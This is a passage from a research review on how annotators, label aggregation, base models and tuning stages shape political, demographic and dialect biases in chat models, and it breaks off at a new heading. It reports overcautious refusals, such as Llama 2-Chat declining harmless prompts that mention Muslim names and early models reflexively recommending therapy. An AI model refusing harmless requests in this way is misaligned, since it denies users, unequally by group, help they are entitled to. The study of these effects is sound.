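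Chance is unlikely to explain all of these differences. The regressions contain 70 demographic comparisons, of which about 3.5 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Seven were significant, and four of those had p-values of 0.001 or less. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference to any of the five qualities.

#### How much the finished models differed

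The researchers then tuned seven chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the ratings. All seven were uncensored, and at least four were already instruction-tuned. The group comparisons used DPO, so there was no separate reward model. The researchers built the preference pairs by treating the higher-rated response as preferred.

The researchers tuned one version of each model on women's toxicity ratings and another on men's. They did the same with emotional awareness ratings from liberals and conservatives, and from White and Black participants. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. GPT-4o-mini then scored the tuned models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

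| Training choice compared | Quality scored | Difference between the tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings or men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower with women's |
| Five-point scale or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 lower with five points |
| All ratings or a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 lower with all ratings |
| Liberals' ratings or conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher with liberals' |
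| White participants' ratings or Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher with White participants' |

A difference of 0.049 means GPT-4o-mini classified about five more answers in every hundred as emotionally aware. All three group differences were statistically significant, but they were small compared with the effect of tuning. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between using women's ratings and men's.

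Ali and colleagues report the effects of the scale and the voting method as 22% and 53%, which makes them sound much larger than the group effects. These percentages compare one reduction in toxicity with another. For example, the reduction of 0.242 with the five-point scale is 22% larger than the reduction of 0.198 with the two-point scale. The absolute difference, 0.044, is close to the effect of the raters' gender.

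The groups may have made little difference because they mostly wanted the same thing. Tuning on emotional awareness ratings alone lowered toxicity by about 0.15, and tuning on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068. The models probably learned to avoid crude answers in general, which they would have learned from any group's ratings. A chat model that already avoids such answers has less room to improve in this way.

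#### Whose idea of emotional awareness?

Black participants rated responses higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, yet the models tuned on Black participants' ratings scored lower. General leniency can't explain this if each preference pair compares ratings by the same people. The models may have learned more about recognising emotions from White participants' ratings, or GPT-4o-mini's scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to White participants' standards.

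Researchers could separate these explanations by asking members of both groups to judge the tuned models' answers. Ali and colleagues instead had two experts check 50 responses, and the experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini 85% of the time. This agreement supports using GPT-4o-mini in place of those two experts, but it doesn't show that Black and White participants would agree with its scores.

The consistent results across seven models are also weaker evidence than seven independent results would be, because all seven models learned from the same people. The study had 138 Black participants, who could give at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If they happened to rate more erratically than the White participants in the comparison, all seven models could show the effect even if ethnicity had nothing to do with it.

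Noise from individual training runs is less of a concern. On a test of general knowledge, the versions tuned on liberals' ratings scored between 2.8 points higher and 2.7 points lower than those tuned on conservatives' ratings, and the average gap across the seven models was close to zero. The researchers could have measured the noise from the choice of people by splitting their participants at random and tuning a model on each half, but they report no such comparison.

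#### Does disagreement make training safer?

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 when using the majority vote. Ali and colleagues infer that disagreement between raters contains information about safety that voting discards.

Their other results support a narrower conclusion. Averaging the ratings of each response also hides who disagreed, but it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. Choosing one rater at random reduced it by 0.146, close to the result of the majority vote. With about three raters and five possible answers, all the raters can easily choose different answers, and because the researchers broke ties randomly, the "majority vote" is then one rater's answer. Averaging may have worked better because it used every rater's answer and took into account how far apart the answers were.

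The amount of training data also differed. Training only on responses about which all raters agreed reduced toxicity by just 0.039, but raters disagreed about 85% of the responses, leaving few to train on. Converting the original five-point answers to a two-point scale discarded every neutral rating. Because the answers were converted, the experiment doesn't show how people would have answered if given only two options.

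### Varying the mixture of opinions

Because annotator pools usually contain a mix of groups, Liu and colleagues (October 2026) varied the share of labels representing each group from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

They used questions from OpinionQA, the collection of American survey questions that Elle used to audit reward models, and took a group's most common answer as its label instead of recruiting annotators. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale.

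These labels can exaggerate how much groups differ. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans answer yes to a question, the Democratic label is yes and the Republican label is no, even though the groups differ by only four percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that the two parties' answers were similar on many of the study's questions. A corpus with 60% Democratic labels therefore differs from one with 60% Democratic annotators.

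For training, the researchers took half of the questions and had a language model write 25 reworded versions of each, which gave 2,500 examples for the comparison of parties. They held back the other half to test whether a lean would spread to new questions.

They trained the base models of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which had only been pretrained. Every model first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate the labelled answers. Some were then trained further with DPO, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or with both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

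#### The models leaned further than their labels

Liu and colleagues measured each model's lean as

agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

A score of 0.5 means that the model matches both groups equally often. When 60% of the labels came from Democrats, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.72 after supervised fine-tuning alone, 0.75 when DPO followed, and 0.70 when GRPO followed. When 70% of the labels came from college graduates, Llama's agreement with graduates reached 0.97 after DPO.

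These scores are for the original wordings of questions that the models had seen in reworded form. The researchers tested 45 combinations of model, demographic trait and training method. In 44 of them, the models on average leaned further than their labels. The exception was Qwen on education when DPO came last. The average excess was 13 to 17 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 0.2 to 8.4 points when DPO and then GRPO followed.

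Part of this excess arises because the researchers recorded only the answer to which a model gave the highest probability. If a model trained on a 60–40 mixture of two answers gives them probabilities of exactly 60% and 40%, it has copied the mixture perfectly, but its recorded answer will always be the more common one. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities. The amplification shrank, most for supervised fine-tuning, but did not disappear.

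Reasoning before answering also made a difference. In another set of runs, the researchers trained the models to write out their reasoning first, using examples that GPT-5.4 had written to support the labelled answers. More Democratic labels still produced more Democratic answers, but agreement now followed the label mixture fairly closely, and the majority gained little beyond its share of the labels.

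On the held-back questions, the models leaned the same way as their labels, but usually less strongly. The lean changed most clearly as one group's share rose from 30% to 70% and levelled off beyond that range. On education, the lean was on average about 9 to 22 points smaller than the imbalance in the labels. An unbalanced set of labels can therefore affect answers to questions it does not contain.

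#### The rewards came from a fixed rule

In the GRPO runs, the training program computed rewards directly instead of using a learned reward model. For each prompt, it picked one group's answer at random, with odds set by the label mixture. A response that chose the same option received a reward between 0.7 and 1, depending on how closely its wording matched, and any other choice received zero.

The researchers also set the weight of the KL penalty to zero. The best possible model under these rewards would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority was only 51%. In practice, GRPO usually amplified the majority less than DPO did. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO ran out of useful feedback, because it learns from differences in reward between sampled answers, and these largely vanish once the model gives nearly the same answer every time.

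The experiment is therefore good evidence that unbalanced labels can produce an even more unbalanced chat model. It can't show what a learned reward model would have added or removed, because the fixed rule had no base model to inherit biases from.

### How hard is it to undo a lean?

Liu and colleagues found that balanced DPO left an earlier lean largely in place. When they trained Llama only on Republican answers and then tried to change its lean with DPO, the model stayed on the Republican side until 70% of the new labels were Democratic, at which point it was roughly neutral.

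GRPO could not make this model neutral, even when it rewarded only Democratic answers, probably because the model almost never produced one and so there was almost nothing to reward. A chat model can therefore keep its starting values even if every reward favours the opposite ones. By contrast, a model trained only on Democratic answers became neutral when at least 80% of the rewarded answers were Republican.

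Using both methods often made a lean harder to remove. The researchers applied DPO and then GRPO to 11 versions of each language model, each with a different starting lean. Four of the Llama versions, five of the Qwen versions and eight of the OLMo versions could not reach equal agreement with the two parties with any mixture in the final stage.

A developer who checks only agreement scores can also miss differences in how equally neutral models respond to pressure. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to disregard the question and choose the answer of the party that the model agreed with less. Llama versions that had been neutral since their first stage switched answers on 58% of the relevant questions. Versions that had become neutral after a Republican or Democratic start switched on 7% and 5%, respectively. These figures rest on three, two and four versions, respectively, so the exact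 rates are uncertain.

### A lean can spread through unrelated answers

Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, a process called distillation. Liu and colleagues tested whether a political, educational or religious lean would pass between models when the answers had nothing to do with opinions.

The researchers chose versions of Llama 3.1 8B that leaned towards opposite groups. Each version answered 5,000 questions from a test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. The researchers then trained smaller Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on those answers and gave them the opinion questions.

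On average, student models agreed with a group more when their teacher model favoured that group than when it had the opposite preference. This held in all three tests and for every family of student models. A shared tendency to pick particular option numbers can't fully explain the result, because the mathematics answers were free text without numbered options.

The researchers had trained the teacher models only on opinion questions, and some had extreme leanings, so an ordinary chat model might pass on its leanings much less strongly. The result still matters for developers who replace crowdworkers with language models, because a model's answers to harmless questions may carry its values. Removing political material from the training data would not necessarily stop the transfer.

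### Keeping old values or acquiring new ones

A chat model may keep leanings from its own starting point or learn those the reward model inherited. In the formula for the best possible chat model, the weight β affects which source matters more.

In an invented example, a chat model advises the future baker either to value independence or to think of the family. The version that starts from Llama recommends independence 60% of the time, and the version that starts from Gemma 40%. A reward model built on Llama scores the independence answer 0.05 higher than the family answer, while one built on Gemma scores it 0.05 lower.

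| Chat model starts from | Reward model built on | Independence recommended, β = 1 | Independence recommended, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 61% | 71% |
| Llama | Gemma | 59% | 48% |
| Gemma | Llama | 41% | 52% |
| Gemma | Gemma | 39% | 29% |

The chat model's starting point matters far more than the reward model when β = 1, but the reward model matters slightly more when β = 0.1. A developer who always built the chat model and the reward model from the same language model would see only the results in the first and last rows, and could not tell whether the starting point or the reward model was responsible for the difference.

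#### Two starting models, two datasets, two algorithms

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* provides the best evidence that a chat model can keep its starting values. The researchers trained instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 using two feedback datasets and two algorithms, covering all eight combinations of model, dataset and algorithm.

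The datasets were Anthropic's crowdsourced data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, which is synthetic and emphasises instruction following, truthfulness and honesty. The algorithms were DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model. In every combination, the model was first trained to imitate the preferred responses in the dataset.

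To measure the models' values, the researchers used a task from psychology. In one item, somebody has baked a cake and asks for an opinion. The model is told how many stars out of five the speaker would privately give the cake, and it chooses what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "not amazing". The researchers then estimated which weights best explained the model's choices:

value of a phrase = ω₁ · informativeness + ω₂ · kindness + ω₃ · impression

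Impression is how well the phrase shows the listener that the speaker is striking a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The model is more likely to choose phrases with a higher value.

Suppose the cake deserves one star, and calling it "not amazing" is two units more informative but one unit less kind than calling it "amazing". If we ignore impression, a speaker with weights of 0.6 on informativeness and 0.2 on kindness prefers "not amazing" by 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 unit. With the weights swapped, the speaker prefers "amazing" by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units.

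These weights shifted most in the first quarter of preference training, but the differences between the Qwen and Llama models persisted and seemed to matter more than the choice of dataset or algorithm. The researchers write only that the base model "may have an outsized impact".

All the PPO runs used the same existing reward model, ArmoRM, regardless of dataset, so a dataset's preference labels could affect the chat model only by determining which responses it imitated before PPO. Only the DPO runs learned directly from the comparisons, so the PPO half of the experiment was a weak test of how much the labels matter.

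Since ArmoRM scored the answers of both the Qwen and the Llama models, a difference between reward models can't explain why the PPO-trained chat models differed. The difference probably came from the starting models, which had been instruction-tuned as well as pretrained, so either stage could have contributed. However, a multiple-choice task about polite remarks is a narrow test, and two model families are too few to show how much the starting model usually matters.

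### The path through the reward model

Researchers have separately tested the effects of labels on chat models (Ali and colleagues; Liu and colleagues), base models on reward models (Christian and colleagues), and reward models on chat models (Shapira and colleagues).

None of these studies tested how changing the annotators affects a finished chat model trained with a learned reward model. None varied the reward model's base separately from the chat model's starting point and compared the resulting chat models' values, either. One experiment could do both. Two annotator pools would judge the same pairs of responses, and researchers would use each pool's labels to train two reward models, one from each of two base models. They would then use each of the four reward models to train chat models from two starting points.

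This would produce eight chat models, the same number as in the politeness study. Researchers would also need to repeat the runs and include randomly divided annotator pools to measure how much the chat models differ by chance. Members of both annotator pools should judge the finished models, so that the result does not depend on one language model's evaluations.

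## Does training on crowdsourced judgements of harm make chat models harmless for everyone?

Harmlessness training can work well on average and still leave some groups with a worse chat model than others. In 2022, Anthropic trained some chat models only on crowdworkers' helpfulness comparisons and others on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the models trained on both were far harder to provoke into harmful answers and were still very helpful. But Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote the prompts meant to provoke the models and also judged the answers, so the result is weak evidence about harms they didn't think of.

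### The conflict with helpfulness

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in Anthropic's reward models. A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful response, and one trained only on harmlessness labels did equally badly on helpfulness. Larger reward models did better when trained on a mixture of the two. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

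Early versions of Anthropic's chat model often recommended therapy or professional help when a user expressed any displeasure. Anthropic attributed this to how it had collected the labels. During red-teaming, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses, and the conversation continued from that response. The data therefore contained many responses to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests, and a flat refusal was an easy way to score well. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the problem.

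Anthropic also checked how positively its models completed sentences about people of different races and religions. RLHF made the completions more positive for every group, but the researchers could not tell whether the differences between groups had changed, partly because of their sentiment software, which gave a score near zero to a sentence that described an atheist as sceptical of religious dogma. In a separate test of gender and occupation, the RLHF models' biases closely followed those of the language models they started from.

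Anthropic soon reduced its reliance on human judgements of harm. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how the company trained harmless assistants, starting from models that had received human feedback only on helpfulness. Anthropic's crowdsourced harmlessness labels remain important because the company published them, and other developers have used the dataset to train more than 200 models.

### What the harmlessness labels contain

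In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited that dataset. They read a random tenth of the roughly 42,000 conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as more harmless. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and crowdworkers had presumably picked them because the alternative was worse. Only one researcher classified each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain.

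A reward model can learn from a comparison between a bad response and a worse one, so a harmful response marked as preferred isn't necessarily mislabelled. But when developers also use the preferred responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the chat model learns to imitate the harmful ones. DPO on this dataset usually begins with that step.

Because Anthropic chose not to define "harmful", crowdworkers also wrote prompts that varied widely. Some asked about violent crime, and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Training gives equal weight to the comparisons from all of these prompts.

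The auditors found that "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the helpfulness prompts. A model trained on both sets could learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of an attack, even in an innocent question.

### Removing the identity terms

To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues started with GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B, which had only been pretrained. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. They trained one version on only the helpfulness data, another on the full dataset, and a third on a filtered dataset that excluded every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms.

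The researchers gave each model safe and unsafe prompts from XSTest, a test of whether models refuse harmless requests. The versions trained only on helpfulness refused at most 1.4% of either kind. The others refused far more:

| Starting model | Safe prompts refused, full data | Safe prompts refused, filtered data | Unsafe prompts refused, full data | Unsafe prompts refused, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
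| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Training on the harmlessness data clearly increased refusals, but the researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some may have been apologies for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's answers after training on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. GPT-2 may have learned to apologise from the failed answers that crowdworkers preferred.

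Refusals also depended heavily on the group a prompt mentioned. Each identity term was inserted in turn into 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination. After training on the full data, GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned "African American" and 88% of those that mentioned "hispanic", but only 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". Training on the filtered data lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

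This supports the idea that the dataset links identity terms with harm, but filtering also removed some of the harmlessness training. After filtering, GPT-2's refusal rate fell by about 11 percentage points on safe prompts and 12 points on unsafe ones, so it may simply have become less cautious. Removing the same number of harmlessness conversations at random would show how much of the drop came from the identity terms. The differences between groups could also partly reflect what GPT-2 learned in pretraining.

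The researchers chose old, small models because these had no extensive safety training that could confound the results. A larger model might refuse fewer safe prompts, since Anthropic's larger reward models were better at combining helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Llama 2 and the names in a prompt

Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) studied a widely used chat model in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*. They distinguish representational harm, in which a system repeats demeaning stereotypes, from quality-of-service harm, in which it works less well for some groups. Reducing stereotypes can make the service worse if the model avoids them by refusing to answer.

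The researchers wrote harmless sentence openings based on stereotypes that Meta had already tested for, such as "[NAME] got into the plane to". They put every name on their list into every sentence, gave the 1,792 prompts to each model three times and classified the answers by hand. Llama 1 7B, which had received less safety work, gave harmful answers 6% of the time and essentially never refused. All three sizes of Llama 2-Chat gave almost no harmful answers but often refused:

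| Chat model | Refusals, all names | Refusals, Muslim names | Refusals, White American names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 22% | 31% | 2% |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 20% | 29% | 4% |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 44% | 50% | 32% |

These figures include refusals that were harmful because they implied something bad about the person. For example, when the largest model was asked to complete a sentence about John signing up his children, it added an art class, but when the parent was Mohammed, it declined to suggest activities that might promote violence. An automatic toxicity classifier found none of the Llama 2 answers toxic, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem.

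The sentences were identical except for the names, so the names probably caused the differences. The researchers had asked Llama 2-Chat 7B to suggest names, and the figures for each group depend on which ones they used. For example, the chat models refused more often for common Muslim names such as Mohammed and Fatima than for Shaheen or Jafar.

It is much less clear which part of training was responsible. Meta used supervised safety training as well as RLHF, and it set its own safety guidelines, so a cautious company policy could have increased refusals even with unbiased annotators. Llama 1's harmful answers suggest that pretraining had already introduced similar stereotypes. Safety training may then have changed how they appeared, from insulting answers to refusals. The study can't confirm this for Llama 2 because it didn't test the model before safety training.

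Later work found that newer models still refuse some harmless prompts because of identity words. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a Llama 3 8B model refused the prompt "Judaism is my heritage and my identity." However, the differences between groups were small after the researchers adjusted for how often each group appeared in toxic prompts: up to 1.2% in Llama 3 8B and 2.2% in Teuken, a European model, and often smaller in frontier models. This test differed from the one with names, so the figures don't show how much Llama improved.

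Chat models can also protect some groups from abuse better than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that whether models refused a request for hateful text depended on the gender, nationality, religion or sexual orientation of the people it targeted. A low refusal rate is therefore good when members of a group ask harmless questions but bad when other users ask for attacks on them.

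### Dialects, languages and countries

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, looked beyond refusals to how well chat models work for people around the world. They compared four chat models with the pretrained model each was built on, Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, and tested any intermediate versions that developers had released. Only Llama 2 Chat had learned from human feedback. The other three had learned from GPT-4's feedback, so crowdworkers' labels can't directly explain the effects of their preference training.

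#### A word game in three kinds of English

In the dialect test, a model read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Before tuning, Llama guessed correctly about 5% of the time and Mistral about 8%, with gaps of about one percentage point between dialects. After tuning, the largest gap was 17.1 points.

Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning. For example, one fine-tuned version of Mistral improved by 29.3 points on American English, 20.3 on Nigerian English and 15.2 on Indian English. Preference tuning changed the results much less, although it significantly improved one model, Zephyr, on American English. The bias against African American Language that Mire and colleagues found in reward models therefore can't be the main cause of the gap.

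Supervised fine-tuning may have exposed an existing gap, because a model that can barely play the game will do badly in every dialect, even those it understands. The players' conversations also differed, so the American hints may have been easier for these models.

More recent evidence also suggests that several stages of training contribute to dialect gaps. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) cites 2026 work by Elle in which these gaps accumulated during training, and reward models favoured one dialect on some tasks and another on others.

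#### Languages other than English

Tuning helped with many other languages, even though the developers mainly wanted English-speaking assistants. Ryan and colleagues tested nine languages. On multiple-choice reading questions, most languages improved significantly and none got significantly worse. On a task that required finding the answer in a passage, the Tülu and Starling models improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six. All four chat models got worse in Bengali, by 0.8% to 12.7%.

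A simple explanation is the supervised training data. About 13% of Tülu's examples were in languages other than English, mostly by accident, while Zephyr's were 99.9% English. Only 71 of Tülu's examples were in Bengali, and none of Zephyr's were.

#### Opinions from and about other countries

The researchers also compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. Tuning moved the models towards American opinions relative to those of people in Jordan, China and Nigeria. These were the changes from Llama 2 to Llama 2 Chat:

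| Country compared with the United States | American lead in agreement before tuning | American lead in agreement after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The gaps between the United States and Germany or Australia did not change significantly. Meta has not released the version of Llama 2 between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so the researchers could not tell which stage caused the shift. Tuning can also make a model more confident in its most likely answer, and that alone can change which country's spread of answers is closest to the model's, as the scale of the rewards could in Elle's audit.

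A biased reward model doesn't always produce a biased chat model. In a further test, Ryan and colleagues used the Starling reward model to score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. On average, it ranked the United States second, behind Morocco. Its ranking of a smaller set of countries correlated at 0.85 with Americans' opinions of those countries in a 2023 Gallup poll.

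The chat model trained with these rewards did not adopt the ranking. Its preferences, measured by the probabilities it gave to the same answers, stayed close to those of the original Mistral model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the training prompts seldom raised such questions, so the reward model had little chance to influence the answers. But probability is an imperfect measure of opinion because it also depends on how often a country's name appears in text, so the test could have missed a small change.

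### Gender-diverse people and the stages of tuning

Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, provide the clearest breakdown by training stage. They tested 16 versions of Llama 1 and Pythia for bias against transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse people. Each model continued sentences such as "Alex is genderfluid and", and a classifier judged whether the text portrayed the person negatively. The table gives the percentage of negative texts for gender-diverse identities minus the percentage for binary ones:

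| Starting model | Only pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

In Pythia 2.8B, the gap after both stages was the same as in the pretrained model. In Llama 13B, less than a third of the final gap was present in the pretrained model, and supervised fine-tuning added most of the rest. In Llama 7B, supervised fine-tuning and DPO each added about three points.

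DPO without supervised fine-tuning narrowed the gap in both Pythia models, barely changed it in Llama 7B and more than doubled it in Llama 13B. Preference tuning can therefore affect this bias differently in different models, even with the same data and method.

The classifier may overstate prejudice in some of these texts. After DPO, for example, Llama 13B described a bigender person as "living a lie, afraid that if her bosses find out they will fire her". Calling the person's life a lie is demeaning, but the classifier might also rate a sympathetic account of workplace discrimination as negative. Social rejection and hardship were two of the most common themes in texts that became more negative after tuning.

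#### Possible sources of the added bias

The tuning data combined Anthropic's comparisons with data from OpenAssistant and Reddit. Ovalle and colleagues found 1,043 examples with gender-diverse terms in the Reddit data, 250 in Anthropic's and 12 in OpenAssistant's. Some of the Reddit examples came from arguments about transgender athletes. If this material caused the bias, forum users may have contributed more to it than paid crowdworkers.

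Ovalle and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning on preferred responses is especially damaging, which is plausible given how many of those responses in Anthropic's data were harmful. But they did not retrain the models without those examples, and they say that separating the effect of the preference data from existing bias was beyond their study.

They also examined the implicit rewards of the eight models trained with DPO, using 15,600 pairs of insulting statements that differed only in whether the target was a gender-diverse or a binary group. Seven of the models gave the higher reward to the statement about the gender-diverse group significantly more than half the time, and Llama 13B did so in 91.5% of pairs after both stages of tuning. They did not test matched pairs of compliments, so the models may partly have favoured the identity terms themselves.

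To see whether the bias came from the starting model, Ovalle and colleagues compared these choices with the model's probabilities before DPO. The correlations were weak for Llama (0.08 to 0.21) and zero or negative for Pythia. However, this doesn't show that the starting model's bias was gone, because a bias that DPO left unchanged would not appear in the implicit reward.

Newer work also finds gender differences after supervised fine-tuning. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026), tuning reduced the variety of meaning in female-coded profiles relative to male-coded ones when the prompt gave the person's gender. The difference was 0.73 standard deviations after supervised fine-tuning, 0.67 after DPO and 0.72 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so preference tuning seems to have added little. Supervised fine-tuning also made female-coded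 profiles relatively more positive when the prompt gave the gender, but relatively more negative when the model had to assume it.

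## Which remedies reduce these biases, and what do they cost?

Developers can recruit different annotators, combine their labels differently, replace the annotators with a language model or start from a different base model. Some of these remedies have produced measurable gains, but each has a drawback, and few tests show that a less biased reward model led to a less biased chat model.

### Drawing annotators by lottery

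Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as some citizens' assemblies do. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applied it to PRISM, with quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age set to match US adults. An algorithm then computed a lottery over the panels that met every quota. The lottery makes the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, so that people with rare traits have a reasonable chance of a place.

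The researchers used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew 145 people and trained a chat model only on those people's comparisons. For the Soft Panel, they kept all 1,394 participants and weighted each person i by p_i, that person's chance of selection. If L_i is the average training loss on person i's comparisons and k is the panel size, then

Hard Panel loss = (1/k) · (sum of L_i over the people drawn)

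Soft Panel loss = (1/k) · (sum of p_i · L_i over everyone)

The Soft Panel loss equals the Hard Panel loss averaged over all panels the lottery could draw. Both use each person's average loss, so prolific annotators get no extra influence.

Sana and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO. For comparison, they trained one version on all of PRISM without weights and another on PRISM's representative US sample. They judged the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers.

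| Comparison | How often the first model ranked higher |
|---|---|
| Hard Panel or all of PRISM | 61.8% |
| Hard Panel or US sample | 57.6% |
| Soft Panel or all of PRISM | 52.0% |

These results don't establish that representation caused the Hard Panel's lead. If the demographic mix were the main cause, the Soft Panel should have gained much of the same advantage, because its loss is the average over all possible panels. The Hard Panel may have contained an unusually useful set of people, or its model may have benefited from more repetition of each comparison. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so each comparison appeared about twice when training on all of PRISM, about 12 times for the US sample, and about 20 times for the Hard Panel.

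Sana and colleagues also shortened training on the two smaller datasets until those models' weights had changed about as much as the other models' weights. The order stayed the same, but each of the Hard Panel's comparisons still appeared about 12 times in training. A model trained on comparisons from 145 randomly chosen people would help separate these explanations, but none of the five models in the main comparison was trained this way.

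The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest, since only 56 of its 145 members came from PRISM's US studies. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and ranked the answers, so the test doesn't show that Americans would prefer the Hard Panel's model.

The Hard Panel discards about 90% of the comparisons, which is expensive if a developer has already paid for them. Both methods require sensitive information, such as annotators' religion and marital status, and Sana and colleagues acknowledge that this creates risks of privacy violations and misuse.

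Even on a perfectly representative panel, the majority can outvote a minority. Suppose a group that makes up 10% of the population prefers response A 90% of the time, while everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. Response A gets 36% of the labels and therefore the lower reward.

### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also consult the public about the rules that annotators or AI judges apply. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants. The respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised it based on the disagreements. OpenAI had earlier run pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules.

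In Coyne's terms, a survey like this treats the public's views as evidence. It would give the public authority only if the sample were representative and the company had agreed to be bound by the result. Broad agreement can also hide a small group's strong objection.

A better labelling rule reduces bias in a chat model only if human or model labellers apply it as intended. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train one chat model on labels made under the old rules and another on labels made under the revised rules, then ask the public to compare them.

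### Predicting a spread of scores

Keeping disagreement in the training data helped somewhat in Ali and colleagues' experiment, but an ordinary reward model still reduces it to one score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. In one simple version, the range is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and training fits both numbers to the labels:

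P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

In the bakery example, suppose the encouraging answer, A, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, because people disagree sharply about it. The cautious answer, B, has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer who uses the mean would favour A. A developer who subtracts one standard deviation from the mean, to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike, would score A at −2 and B at 0.3, and so favour B.

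Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a cautious rule of this kind on their jailbreak pairs, and it made the reward models less likely to favour the harmful response. They tested it only on existing responses, so the result doesn't show that a finished chat model would improve.

A cautious rule can also give a small group too much power. If some annotators strongly dislike any favourable mention of a religion, the rule would penalise useful answers about that religion even if most people liked them. Careless labels can also widen the predicted range. Ordinary comparisons don't record how strongly people feel, so the range depends partly on the curve the developer assumes.

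A spread of scores also does not show who holds which view. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) imagine two equally large groups, one that chooses an answer 80% of the time and one that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that reverses the two figures still predicts the correct overall share, 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. To give each user a suitable answer, the developer needs some information about that user.

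### Tuning a model for each person

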